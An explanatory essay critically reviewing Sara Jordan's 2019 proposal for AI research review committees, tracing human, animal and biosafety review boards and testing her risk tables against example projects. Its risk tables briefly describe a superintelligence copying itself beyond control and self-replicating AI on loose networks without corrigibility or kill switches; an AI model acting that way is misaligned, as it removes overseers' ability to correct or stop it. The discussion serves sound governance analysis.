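# Sara R. Jordan's "Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee" (Future of Privacy Forum, 2019)

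## The 2019 report and the review boards it draws on

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) is a paper by Sara R. Jordan, a scholar of public administration, on how to build committees that would judge the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) research before it begins. In the United States, researchers who experiment on people, on animals or with recombinant DNA (genetic material cut and joined in a laboratory) usually have to submit their plans to a committee first. No such requirement covers AI research as a field. Jordan traces the history of these three kinds of committee and takes parts from each to design a fourth, an AI research review committee (AIRC).

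The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington nonprofit that brings companies, academics and consumer advocates together on data privacy, published the paper in October 2019. It runs to 25 pages, including a four-page bibliography. Jordan wrote it alone, as an academic, and joined FPF's staff later. The title page lists her as chair of the Center for Public Administration and Policy at Virginia Tech. In a notice about a related project, *FPF Receives Grant To Design Ethical Review Process for Research Access*, FPF said she "will be cooperating" with it and called her design "one model".

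Jordan nonetheless had close ties to her publisher, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). She left Virginia Tech in 2020 and became a policy counsel at FPF. Part of the job description in FPF's *FPF Welcomes New Staff to Focus on Artificial Intelligence and Mobility* repeats, almost word for word, a vacancy FPF had advertised two months before the paper came out, in *Policy Council, Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2019). Her FPF staff page, *Sara Jordan*, gives her title as senior researcher for AI and ethics, and now describes that job in the past tense.

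### Many calls for oversight, few designs

Jordan begins by complaining that many people had called for ethical review of AI research, but almost none had said what the reviewing body should look like. It was unclear whether one board would handle everything from language programs to superintelligence, and whether it would sit in a university, in the US federal government or above national governments. It was also unclear whether the board could stop a project, and who would be responsible for the damage if it approved a bad one.

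The proposals she cites support her point, mostly because they were proposals for something else. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued for a new federal agency in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, published by Brookings in 2014. He opened with complaints that Toyota cars accelerated without warning. The road-safety regulator could not analyze the cars' software by itself and had to borrow engineers from NASA. Calo wanted a small standing body with that kind of expertise to advise other agencies and lawmakers, fund basic robotics research, convene interested parties and file briefs in court cases. He thought a general enforcement regime would be "highly undesirable" so early, and he did not list vetting individual research projects among the body's tasks. Jordan, who cites a shorter magazine piece of his from the same year, describes the commission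 as a body to govern research, which goes well beyond what Calo proposed in the Brookings paper.

In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach observed that dozens of agencies, companies, standards bodies and advocacy groups were issuing overlapping rules and advice on each new technology. They proposed a committee for each field to coordinate these efforts "like an orchestra conductor". It would identify duplications and gaps, and look first to soft law (standards, codes and certification schemes without the force of legislation) to fill the gaps. It would not read research protocols either.

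Jordan also cites a one-page item by Rafael Calvo and Dorian Peters, published in *Nature* in 2018, whose title calls for ethics review of AI surveillance studies. She draws too on the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, a project of the engineers' association IEEE, and is a member of the initiative. Its draft chapter *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design* recommended that engineers receive ethics training, that companies have a "chief values officer", and that specialists in how values differ between cultures take a leading role on ethics committees.

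Calo had also proposed "Consumer Subject Review Boards", small committees with mixed expertise that would apply principles fixed in advance to companies' research on consumer data. This proposal is closer to Jordan's own, but her bibliography omits it. The Future of Privacy Forum grant notice presents it as a forerunner of its own project.

Jordan makes an exception for Ronald Sandler, John Basl and Steven Tiell, crediting their 2019 paper for Northeastern University's Ethics Institute and the consultancy Accenture, *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, with "some preliminary work" on design. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett later called the paper the most important earlier work for his purposes, but found that it covered only a handful of design choices, without much detail. He was writing about boards inside leading AI companies, so his finding doesn't directly support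 Jordan's claim about research review, but he found much the same gap in a related area.

In late March 2019, Google announced a hastily assembled outside council of eight members to guide its AI work. It dissolved the council in early April, after eight days by the count of Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022). The immediate cause was the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose stance on LGBTQ rights led hundreds of Google employees to sign a petition for her removal. Kaye, in *A push for meaningful corporate data research ethics reviews is underway*, also reported that the council was to meet four times a year and had little authority, a weakness that would have remained without the dispute. Jordan cites the episode only in passing, among the calls for review, but it helps her case because who chooses the members and what they may decide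 are both questions of design.

Jordan turns for answers to three types of committee that have worked under federal rules for decades, and about half the paper is a history of them. By her count, on September 1, 2019, federal offices listed 11,913 institutional review boards (IRBs) for research on people and 1,362 institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) for recombinant DNA. For research on animals, she also counted 1,152 institutional animal care and use committees (IACUCs) in the United States and 339 institutions abroad with federal approval for one.

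### Research on people: shared principles and a binding promise

IRBs are the committees most people have in mind when they propose ethics review for AI. Jordan traces them to the Nuremberg Code, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, and a 1966 article by the physician Henry Beecher. Judges drew up the Code after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Beecher's article described numerous American studies that had put patients at undue risk, mostly without telling them. Jordan dates the Code to 1946, but the court delivered it in August 1947. She dates the first Declaration of Helsinki to 1948 on one page and to 1964 on the next. The correct date is 1964; the association adopted its Declaration of Geneva, a pledge for doctors, in 1948. She also says the 1964 text describes review boards "in limited terms", but the association first added committees to the declaration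 in the 1975 revision.

The Tuskegee scandal turned principles into American law. In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing Black men in Alabama with syphilis without treating them. Jordan stresses that no outsider had evaluated the study and that the men had neither safeguards nor compensation. The public now had reason to fear that researchers could exempt themselves from the law and ordinary morality to satisfy their curiosity.

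A national commission responded with the Belmont Report, which it worked on from 1976 to 1978. The short report rests on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice in who bears the burdens of research. It had no legal force until the Common Rule of 1991, a federal regulation (45 CFR 46) that, by Jordan's count, 18 agencies and departments apply to the research they sponsor. Under the rule, a researcher writes a protocol that states the study's purpose and explains how they will choose and approach subjects, obtain consent and handle the subjects' data. A board of at least five people, one of them from outside the institution, then decides how much scrutiny the project needs. It may exempt harmless work or send a worrying study to the full board. To approve a study, the board must find that the researcher has minimized the risks, the remaining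 risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, the choice of subjects is fair and consent is properly arranged. Researchers who skip the process can face misconduct charges or lose their publications.

Rules alone did not ensure that studies in different towns would be equally safe, so the government added assurances. An assurance is a formal commitment by the whole institution to follow the rules. An official with the power to bind the institution makes it, and other federal agencies can rely on it. Registering a board, by contrast, only notifies the federal government that the board exists. Assurances are the feature of IRBs that Jordan most wants for AI, together with an equivalent of the Belmont Report for the committees to apply. She also proposes a public register of projects, modeled on clinical trial registries. She concedes that assurances do not make every board review in the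 same way, and claims only that they set a minimum the public can verify.

The Common Rule's definitions make it hard to simply hand AI research to the IRBs. The rule defines a "human subject" as a living person about whom an investigator obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum notice, much research on company data falls outside the boards' review because someone else collected the data earlier, because the data are public or because no federal money is involved. A project can therefore affect very many people without having any human subjects as the regulation defines them.

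### Research on animals: the power of the veterinarian

Public disgust at animal experiments began long before any committee reviewed them. Jordan mentions the Brown Dog affair in Britain, blindness studies at the University of California, Riverside, and a 1966 article in *Life* magazine that used the image of concentration camps. She groups the demands behind such protests into three kinds: keeping pets out of laboratories, giving people with veterinary knowledge a part in oversight, and letting the animals live decently and die without pain.

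Between 1960 and 1963, a group of veterinarians in Chicago organized review boards, wrote what became the standard guide to the care of laboratory animals, and founded an accreditation body now called AAALAC International. Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966 but did not require research institutions to have these review committees until it amended the Act in 1985. Jordan's account does not distinguish the original Act from this later requirement. The committees enforce principles known as the three Rs. Researchers should replace animals with other methods where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine procedures so that the animals suffer less.

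Jordan focuses on the veterinarians on animal committees, who she says gained real power over pain relief, surgery, housing and exercise, and whose number and influence grew over time. She argues that an AIRC should likewise have to include "robot veterinarians", people directly involved in the life cycle of AI systems, and give them a say in the substance of decisions. The comparison is weakened by a difference in roles. A veterinarian on an animal committee is there to protect the animals and can oppose the scientist, whereas an AI engineer on an AIRC would more likely be the applicant's colleague, with the same training and perhaps the same hopes for the work. Jordan wants robot veterinarians to provide both technical knowledge and a voice for the system under study, but an engineer can have the knowledge without speaking for the system.

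Jordan's case for accreditation is also weak. She rates AAALAC as more powerful and more global than its counterpart for human research, but notes that critics question whether accredited laboratories treat animals any better. She falls back on the claim that accreditation "seems to allay some public concerns". That may be true, but it doesn't show that accreditation protects research subjects.

### Recombinant DNA: sorting by risk

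Biosafety committees began with scientists' worries about their own work. In 1973 participants at a conference on nucleic acids published their concern about new techniques for joining DNA from different organisms, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments. The voluntary moratorium lasted until February 1975, when a meeting at Asilomar, California, replaced it with precautions graded by risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these into guidelines the next year. Unlike the reforms after Tuskegee, these controls came before any known disaster. Jordan writes that the public had heard promises of better crops and medicines but now also feared a man-made apocalypse.

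An IBC has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and must include a biosafety officer if the institution does large-scale or high-containment work. Its central job is risk assessment. The system sorts organisms and toxins into four risk groups, based on factors such as how infectious and virulent they are, how they spread and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Higher groups get closer scrutiny. Separately, the NIH guidelines sort experiments into six levels, which Jordan lists with examples.

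| NIH level | Who must act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | IBC and the NIH director approve | Giving a microbe a drug resistance that could compromise control of a disease |
| III-B | IBC approves; NIH reviews containment | Cloning extremely potent toxins |
| III-C | IBC and IRB approve; NIH reviews before anyone enrolls | Putting recombinant genetic material into a person |
| III-D | IBC approves before the work starts | Permanently altering an animal's genome, at the second containment level or above |
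| III-E | Researcher notifies the IBC at the start | Permanently altering a rodent's genome, at the lowest containment level |
| III-F | Exempt | Buying or transferring genetically altered rodents |

Many IBCs have since taken on security work too. Two 2002 laws regulate organisms and toxins that could be turned into weapons, and a 2012 policy covers dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to do serious harm. When a planned study falls under that policy, the funding agency must obtain a thorough review and a plan for reducing the risk.

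Jordan thinks the IBC is probably the best model for an AIRC, because it deals with the most uncertain science of the three. She mainly takes from it the practice of matching scrutiny to risk, with the most dangerous projects referred to a higher committee. In biology, that was the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), a 15-member NIH committee that held public hearings on projects that a local committee or NIH thought needed further review. IRBs and IACUCs have no such national committee above them.

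By the time Jordan's paper appeared, IBCs no longer had a national committee reviewing individual projects either. In April 2019, NIH revised its guidelines, ended the RAC's review of individual projects and turned it into the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), a forum for discussing the science, safety and ethics of new technologies. The revision also dropped the NIH review that Jordan's table still lists for research on people. Her historical pages report the RAC's change of role, but her design pages describe NExTRAC as an additional check on risky projects, which was the RAC's role before April 2019. She uses it as the model for a national AI committee, the Federal AIRC. She does not ask why NIH stopped reviewing individual projects nationally, which anyone proposing such review for AI would want to know.

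## Who would sit on the committee, what it would review and who could give it authority

The only job of Jordan's committee would be to judge what kind of harm a particular AI research project might do, and how much. It should protect human well-being, animals, the biome (the living environment) and the infrastructure of national security. Jordan counts machine learning, neural networks and work with big data as AI research, so a statistician mining hospital records might have to apply to the same committee as someone building a robot.

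She also says the committee should not assess whether a project is technically feasible, criticize its methods or settle arguments about the overall value of AI research. It also would not oversee basic research that has only a hypothetical future connection to AI. These limits make sense as a defense against the familiar complaint that IRBs drift from protecting people into telling researchers how to do their work.

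Some of the limits would be hard to keep, though. The danger of an AI project can depend on its methods, such as whether the system can modify itself or reach the internet, so a committee that finds the risk too high will probably ask for a different method. Basic research would also be hard to review. The nonprofit Partnership on AI, in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), gave the example of a new technique for gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model during training. Such work is so far from any application that nobody could list all its possible consequences. It is AI research, so Jordan's exclusion doesn't cover it, but a committee would struggle to say what harm it was judging.

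Jordan also gives the committee no standard for approval. An IRB has to weigh a study's remaining risks against its expected benefits. AIRC applicants would describe risks and benefits too, but she doesn't say how much benefit would justify how much risk. Presumably the AI equivalent of the Belmont Report, which hasn't been written yet, would settle that.

### Seven people and a voice for AI

The AIRC would have at least seven human members representing expertise in AI design and programming, including at least one "non-affiliated community member". Read literally, this means even the outsider would be an AI expert, though "community member" suggests a layperson. Jordan reserves no seat for an ethicist, a lawyer or a social scientist. The minimum share of outsiders would be one in seven, lower than the one in five on an IRB or the two in five on an IBC, the committee she prefers as a model.

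The Common Rule keeps people with conflicts of interest from judging a protocol. Jordan would require applicants to disclose their conflicts but sets no such requirement for committee members. This is a serious omission because, as Partnership on AI noted, AI academics often hold posts at a university and a technology company at the same time.

Jordan wants another member to speak "for" AI as its capabilities increase. A person would fill the seat at first. She thinks that once AI comes close to full autonomy, committees would have an ethical duty to include AI systems themselves as representatives of the affected community. She suggests "the Arkin test" as a possible threshold but doesn't describe it. She cites two works for it by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, a book on behavior-based robotics and an article on ethical autonomy in unmanned military systems. But a machine's ability to act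 without an operator is a poor guide to whether it has any interests for a representative to defend.

Jordan supports the seat for an AI advocate by comparing it to animal research, where campaigners have asked for places on committees so that someone represents the animals. Hardly anyone disputes that laboratory animals can suffer, and the rules already require committees to limit their pain. But Jordan does not argue that AI systems can suffer, and the remit she proposes does not list them among the things to protect, so the advocate would represent a party whose treatment the committee has no mandate to consider.

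She also proposes that AI systems should eventually review AI research, once developers can program them to follow the AI Belmont Report. A program that checks proposals against a set of principles should be impartial, unlike a representative, and could be useful even if no AI system ever has interests of its own. Jordan doesn't clearly separate the two roles or say whether the seat would carry a vote.

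### What institutions and researchers would have to submit

Each institution would set up its own AIRC, with about the same power as its other review committees and working links to them. It would register the committee with a government office and submit an assurance. An institutional official would take on the responsibilities that come with such a committee, and professional staff would keep minutes, manage the review calendar and track changes to projects. Researchers would fill in a protocol form covering at least:

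- the members of the team and their expertise;
- the systems the project will produce, and any people who will interact with them;
- the expected risks and benefits, both for the team and for the community concerned;
- how long the project will last and where it will take place;
- network access and cybersecurity measures;
- ties to industry and conflicts of interest;
- the plan for sharing results;
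- a dual-use declaration, or an assurance about import and export rules.

The public would learn about projects from a registry. Jordan models it on clinical trial registries, which show where a study takes place, how long it lasts and who pays for it. She expects the registry to build trust in the local committees, even though companies will want to keep some details secret.

She leaves members' training, review techniques and funding to later study, though she mentions research overhead or a fee per protocol as ways to pay. More importantly, she omits what happens after approval. The 2013 Declaration of Helsinki, which she quotes at length, gave ethics committees the right to monitor ongoing studies and required researchers to report serious adverse events to them. Her procedural requirements for an AIRC include neither, although some of the systems it reviews would keep changing after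 approval.

### A national committee that only Congress could authorize

The F-AIRC would rank above the local committees and review the riskiest projects. Jordan writes that Congress would have to explicitly authorize it to review projects regularly and to work with existing offices, such as the one that oversees IRBs. She also wants it to have ties to defense experts and to the national laboratories, whose facilities some AI research may need. She praises the national biosafety committee for publishing its hearings and decisions, which suggests she would want the F-AIRC to do the same.

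Some agency would also have to run the whole system, write its regulations and supervise the assurances. Jordan calls the choice of agency perhaps the most significant in the design but leaves it open. She mentions an independent regulatory commission, an existing body such as the White House science office, and a unit of the Office of Research Integrity, which deals with scientific misconduct. A White House office answers directly to the president, while an independent commission is supposed to keep some distance from him. Jordan is firmer about the local tier. She writes that having one national body review everything would make it clear who was accountable, but the number and range of projects could overwhelm it.

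### How it differs from an institutional review board

People who call for "an IRB for AI" may imagine something close to Jordan's committee, but the two bodies differ on most points.

| | IRB | AIRC |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The people a study involves, or whose identifiable private information it uses | People in general, animals, the biome and national security |
| Consent | Researchers must normally give subjects eight kinds of information | No consent rules of its own |
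| Minimum size | Five, one of them from outside | Seven humans, one of them from outside |
| Expertise | Varied backgrounds, with knowledge of any vulnerable groups it regularly reviews | AI design and programming |
| Risk categories | Broad levels of scrutiny, from exemption to full-board review | Four risk groups, each for AI systems and autonomous systems |
| Federal tier | An office that registers boards and approves assurances | A similar office, plus the F-AIRC to review projects |

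The two bodies treat consent differently because they protect different things. IRB rules require researchers to tell volunteers, among other things, a study's purpose, its foreseeable risks and their right to withdraw, and volunteers can refuse to take part. The public can't refuse the effects of a released system in the same way. The AIRC would therefore have to judge on the public's behalf, which makes its lack of an approval standard and its shortage of outsiders more serious. The IRB would still oversee consent in studies that have participants.

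IRBs already review AI studies whose participants meet the federal definition of human subjects. Partnership on AI explained in 2021 why so much other AI research escapes their review. The rules have gaps for research without federal money and for second-hand data. These gaps matter especially in AI, where private money pays for a lot of the work and developers often train models on data that others collected. An exemption for quality assurance could also cover much of what companies do. When an IRB reviews a project, it generally considers the risks to participants but not the later effects on society. Partnership on AI added that countries run their boards very differently and that the boards are expensive to operate. It therefore concentrated on other measures, mainly ones applied when research is published.

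The paper also suggested that the field explore an advisory body like the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on dual-use biology. Such a body would be much weaker than an F-AIRC. The biosecurity board once recommended cutting parts of some research before publication, but it reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so we don't know whether the scientists would have followed the recommendation.

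### Hazards that Jordan expects

Jordan calls IRBs the "most maligned" of the review committees, and she lists what could go wrong with a new one. Rigid procedures can limit researchers' freedom, take up their time and lose them grant money. Well-meaning institutions can get into trouble with their overseers for missing a single rule. Attempts to get around the regulations have led to politicized committees, stacked memberships, capture by powerful interests, and expertise concentrated among those who govern the system instead of on the boards. Boards without enough resources, power to investigate or a proper appeals process frustrate researchers, some of whom then deliberately break the rules. If the agency behind the boards is weak, nobody has to take the boards seriously.

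Jordan's requirements do little to address this list. They include no appeals process or penalties, and they don't say which agency would lead. The large share of AI specialists and the lack of a rule on members' conflicts of interest make capture more likely. Jordan says she is setting out minimum conditions, so a later regulation could add what is missing, but an appeals process and a conflict-of-interest rule seem basic enough to belong in the minimum.

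Jordan asks who "wears the orange jumpsuit" if AI research goes wrong, a phrase she credits to an IRB manager at Texas A&M University. When several committees review the same project, it could be hard to decide whether an institutional official should face a fine or jail for approving it or for failing to send it to a higher committee. If a learning system does something its makers didn't intend, the researcher, the official and the committee could each deny being "really" responsible. Jordan leaves this question to future legal and ethical research, but it affects the design because officials who fear prison and are unsure of the limits of their liability have a good reason to send everything to the F-AIRC.

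She also leaves open how review would work internationally. AI projects often cross borders, and many combine public funding with company data. She suggests that ISO, the international standards organization, or IEEE could set the standards for ethical evaluation, or perhaps host review committees above the national level. She doesn't explain how such a committee would get power over a laboratory in a country that ignored it.

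### Jordan's second look at authority

Jordan made these unresolved questions her main subject in *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment* (2021). She observed that few of the institutions publishing AI principles both proposed review boards and described how they would work. Those that wanted boards were copying the form of the IRB without the authority that makes it effective. Elected legislators made the law behind IRBs, and by her count 22 federal agencies apply it through the Common Rule. An AI board would lack this legal backing, as well as the established tradition of applied ethics that IRBs draw on.

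Jordan saw no event likely to change this soon. AI research had had no equivalent of the Nuremberg trials, or of the magazine exposé that helped bring about the law on laboratory animals. Soft law might fill the gap, but she doubted that it could alone. She argued that without enforcement, the money to be made from AI would overwhelm the goodwill of those who had volunteered to follow the rules. Voluntary bodies also tend to reorganize whenever a controversy arises, and they publish competing sets of principles from which companies can pick the most convenient. With no outside authority to fix their scope, they may also take on work they were never meant to do.

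AI also has no single profession to regulate. Doctors can police themselves because they share training, licenses and norms. AI research, by Jordan's list, involves computer scientists, specialists in the field of application, managers of computing clusters, and experts in cybersecurity and export rules. Products would add app developers, data engineers and marketing staff. She concluded that the group was unmanageably large even before counting the people the systems affect. Its members must follow different codes of ethics, and she asked which should take priority when a computer scientist's conflicts with an advertiser's. Governments also disagreed on what AI was, as she showed by comparing the European Union, California and Singapore.

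This argument fits poorly with her earlier design, which filled the committee with people who know how to build AI. That design keeps the committee small by leaving out most of the people she later said had a stake.

Jordan proposed a consortium, which would have to build support from the bottom up. She pointed to the Forest Stewardship Council, which gained credibility by working with the World Wildlife Fund and by independently certifying that other organizations followed agreed environmental principles. For AI, she suggested that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), IEEE, Partnership on AI or the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, might take the lead. She added that others could emerge, including her own employer, the Future of Privacy Forum, or a large consulting firm. Any of them would need a lot of capital and a way to shield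 early adopters from damage to their reputations. This route would also depend on the state, because powerful governments would have to choose the organization over its rivals.

She still thought, as she had in 2019, that biosafety committees were the best guide to assessing risk, partly because scientists had started them locally before national oversight developed around them. But she found it hard to see how soft law alone could produce a system of AI boards.

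### Universities, companies and the missing law

This criticism of the 2019 design is weakest for universities, because they depend on federal grants and already have institutional officials and review staff. An agency with the necessary authority could make an AIRC assurance a condition of funding. The lack of a single AI profession would make the committee harder to staff and its judgments less consistent, but IRBs and IBCs cope with a wide range of disciplines too.

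A company that pays for its own research has no federal grant to lose, so Congress would have to pass a law requiring it to submit to review. The Animal Welfare Act, which Jordan cites as an example of Congress using its authority, is a better precedent for this than the Common Rule because it also covers private companies that buy or transport animals for research, whether or not they take federal money.

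Federal policy in 2026 stopped well short of that. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. Developers who join can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, drawing on classified tests of how well they can carry out cyber operations. The order states that its section on these models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing them.

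This is the nearest federal counterpart to the F-AIRC, and it lacks most of what Jordan asked for. It examines models instead of research plans, covers cyber capabilities instead of harm in general, works partly in secret and is voluntary for companies. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It raised the question of whether Congress should require testing before release. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the government can act forcefully against a company even without a standing committee or a published procedure.

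Voluntary rules sometimes become binding. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, traced how a voluntary cybersecurity framework from 2014 became binding on federal agencies in 2017, after officials had built it into annual audits and tied it to budget reviews. Government contracts then helped spread it to private firms. The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights did not become binding, because the government had no comparable leverage over the companies concerned and the bill to enforce it had no sponsor. The federal government buys a lot of AI, so it could ask its suppliers for something like Jordan's assurance. That would not reach laboratories that don't want federal contracts, and as Liu points out, the cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure as a whole. States may move faster. The law firm Pillsbury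 reported in June 2026 that New York and California had passed laws on frontier models, but that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

Even under a federal statute, a company could meet Jordan's minimum with six of its own engineers, one outsider and a colleague to speak for AI, and then ask them to judge a project on which its future depended. Jordan wrote in 2021 that the stakes in commercial AI were high enough to tempt firms to cheat, and that a neutral third party would have to make the decisions. The local committee in her 2019 paper would not be a neutral third party if it sat inside a company.

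## How projects are sorted by risk and matched to a level of review

Jordan's committee would assign each project to a risk group, then use a table to look up who must review it. She wrote two scales with four groups each, one for AI systems and one for autonomous systems such as robots and self-driving cars.

| Risk group | AI systems | Autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to the decision-making capacity or welfare of people or animals. Example: a game that predicts how a player will perform and adjusts to it | No such threat. Example: a robot vacuum |
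| 2 | Limited interference with people's decisions and welfare, or with animal health, if nobody takes precautions in time. Examples: autocorrect that weakens people's grammar; diagnostic software that leaves doctors worse at diagnosis without it | Some users may come to depend on the system, but good remedies are at hand. Example: a Level 3 car, which drives itself in some conditions but needs a human ready to take over |
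| 3 | Significant interference with people's decisions, welfare or self-concept, or with animals' health or integrity as species. Example: AI that bonds emotionally with people, like the robot boy in the film *A.I.* | Some users will probably come to depend on the system and may lose their self-concept. Remedies exist, perhaps only in an early form. Example: a Level 4 car, which needs no human on standby |
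| 4 | Irreparable interference with people or animals, with countermeasures a distant prospect. Example: a superintelligence that copies itself beyond anyone's control | Irreparable interference, including total dependence, with remedies unknown or distant. Example: a fully autonomous humanoid robot |

Both scales are based on how badly a system could interfere with the capacities of people or animals, and on whether anyone knows how to prevent or repair the damage. Jordan took this approach from biosafety committees. For group 3, she adds that developers should work on countermeasures while they develop the system.

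A minor harm can still be impossible to remedy, though. A program that made people slightly but permanently worse at spelling would belong in group 2 based on the severity of the harm, but in group 4 because the harm can't be remedied. Jordan doesn't say which criterion should take priority.

The scales also leave out some obvious harms. Jordan ranks self-driving cars by how dependent their users become, although most people's main worry is that the car will hit someone. A Level 4 car would stay in a higher group than a Level 3 car even if it crashed far less often. Neither scale mentions the biome or national security, although she wants the committee to protect both. Discrimination and fraud would count only if a committee read "welfare" broadly.

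### Six levels of review

Jordan adapted the six NIH levels for recombinant DNA experiments to AI. The F-AIRC, her proposed national committee, would help review projects in the top three.

| Review needed | Risk groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIRC and F-AIRC review | AI 3 and 4; autonomous 3 and 4 | Deploying a system that lacks corrigibility (operators' ability to correct it) or several independent kill switches |
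| AIRC review and F-AIRC advice, including on containment or remedies; possibly IRB or IBC review | AI 3; autonomous 3 | Deploying self-replicating or self-correcting AI on a loosely controlled network, or among people or animals outside a research setting; studying a new computer vision system in everyday driving; testing kill switches in mature systems |
| AIRC approval, IRB or IACUC approval, and F-AIRC advice before people enroll or animals meet the system | AI 2 and 3; autonomous 3 | Pilot studies with healthy volunteers in a controlled setting |
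| AIRC approval before the work starts | AI 2; autonomous 2 | Early tests of autonomous consumer goods without contact with people or animals |
| Notice to the AIRC before the work starts | AI 1; autonomous 1 | Reverse engineering an existing system when the outcome is uncertain |
| Exempt | None specified | Teaching demonstrations on isolated systems; buying commercial AI to study it or teach with it |

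Risk group 3 appears in three rows of the table, so a project's risk group alone doesn't determine its level of review. The level also depends on the project's setting, which only the examples indicate. All three rows involve the F-AIRC, but they differ in whether it gives a full review or only advice, and in whether an IRB must approve the study. Jordan doesn't say whether a local committee could ignore the F-AIRC's advice.

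Other projects don't clearly fit any row. One example is a study that tests a group 2 autonomous system on volunteers, such as a simulator study of a Level 3 car. The row for pilot studies includes only group 3 autonomous systems, and the examples in the row below it exclude contact with people.

The pilot-study row could also create a lot of work for the F-AIRC. A researcher who wanted to try a new adaptive autocorrect program on twenty students would need approval from two local committees and advice from a national one.

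Jordan's exemption is looser than the one she copied from the NIH guidelines. The NIH exemption doesn't apply if the experiment also falls under one of the top three levels. Jordan's table has no such condition, so a laboratory could apparently buy a group 3 system and study it without telling the committee.

### Surveillance and weapons

A separate rule, not in the table, covers dual-use research. In biology, the 2012 federal policy on dual-use research of concern listed seven experimental effects that called for extra oversight, including making an organism more harmful, helping it spread and making it resistant to treatment.

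Jordan's version for AI lists kinds of technology instead. It covers systems designed to watch or constrain people, even if their first use is peaceful or for domestic policing. It also covers tools that could improve existing weapons, and wearable or implanted devices that could alter soldiers' cognitive readiness. Trade controls would probably also apply to exports of such technology. An AIRC could review this work, but Jordan would prefer the F-AIRC to do it.

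The surveillance rule depends on what the developer intended to build. A face-tracking system for the police would clearly qualify, but a general image-recognition model that a police force later adapted probably wouldn't, even though the standard dual-use problem is useful work that someone else can misapply. The biological list handles this better because it is based on what an experiment could produce, whatever its purpose.

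### Three projects put through the table

Suppose a university laboratory wants to test a companion chatbot on volunteers. The chatbot resembles Jordan's emotionally bonding AI, so group 3 fits best, though its makers might argue for group 2. In a supervised study with healthy volunteers, the review would be the same for either group, requiring approval from the AIRC and the IRB, plus advice from the F-AIRC.

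If the volunteers take the chatbot home, the study moves up to the row for use outside research settings. IRB review then becomes only "possible", even though the researchers can no longer watch the volunteers. The Common Rule would still apply to a federally funded study, so the wording may just be careless. The restriction to healthy volunteers is a bigger gap, because the table has no row for studies that recruit lonely or depressed people, who are probably the most at risk from a companion chatbot.

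Suppose a company trains a large language model without any human participants and then releases it to the public. Jordan's committee would review this project, which an IRB would normally never see, and this is the clearest advantage of her design over existing review. But the committee would have to guess, before training, what the finished model could do. If it put the project in group 2, the company would need only local approval to begin. Jordan has no rule for moving the project to a higher group if the model turns out to be more capable than expected.

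The release is just as hard to place. If the company published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone could run a copy and the company couldn't switch it off. That would count as deployment without a kill switch, which needs full review by both committees. A model that stayed on the company's own servers, had reliable off switches and didn't learn after release would match none of the examples, even if millions of people used it. A committee could still send it to the F-AIRC by putting it in group 3, but that would depend on how the members interpreted "significant interference".

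In the third project, engineers want to test kill switches in a mature group 3 system. They would need F-AIRC advice, as would a laboratory that wanted to release self-replicating AI onto a loosely controlled network. This makes some sense, because a powerful system might keep running if the switch failed, and a successful shutdown could do damage if other systems relied on the one that stopped. But developers need redundant kill switches to stay out of the top row and avoid a full national review, so they would have to consult a national committee about testing the same feature that lets them avoid that review. A slow committee would delay safety work. It would be better to let one or two local members approve shutdown tests on isolated systems.

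### The argument for the biosafety model

Jordan gave some of her reasons for copying biosafety committees in 2019 and Jordan added others in 2021. Together they make roughly this argument:

1. Nobody can yet say how likely or how bad the harms of AI research are, and biologists were similarly uncertain about recombinant DNA.
2. Committees without specific risk categories make very different demands of similar projects.
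3. A national committee provides an extra check on the riskiest work, and its published proceedings reduce public fear.
4. Scientists started biosafety review themselves, at a local level, and national oversight grew from there.
5. Recombinant DNA involved many disciplines, and neither scientists nor the public could govern it alone. The same is true of AI.

Both fields face the uncertainty in the first premise, but biologists had more to measure. A biosafety committee can consider an organism's infectious dose and how long it survives in the environment. Cloning a toxin gets extra review if less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight kills half the test animals, and committees in different states can look up the same figure. AI review committees have no agreed measure of how much a chatbot interferes with someone's self-concept, so Jordan's categories could easily reproduce the inconsistency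 she wants to fix.

The fifth premise is true, but it supports a mixed committee of some kind rather than a biosafety committee in particular. IRBs also review work from many disciplines and include outsiders.

The argument also depends on risks being foreseeable. Jordan pointed out in 2021 that review boards assume someone can identify a risk early enough to control it, so they tend to leave out harm to later generations, people unconnected with the study and society at large. She thought AI research was different, partly because some harms can occur before a project begins. Her group 4 consists largely of the far-reaching harms that review boards have traditionally left out. A committee could still ask applicants about them, but the history of biosafety committees gives little reason to expect good answers.

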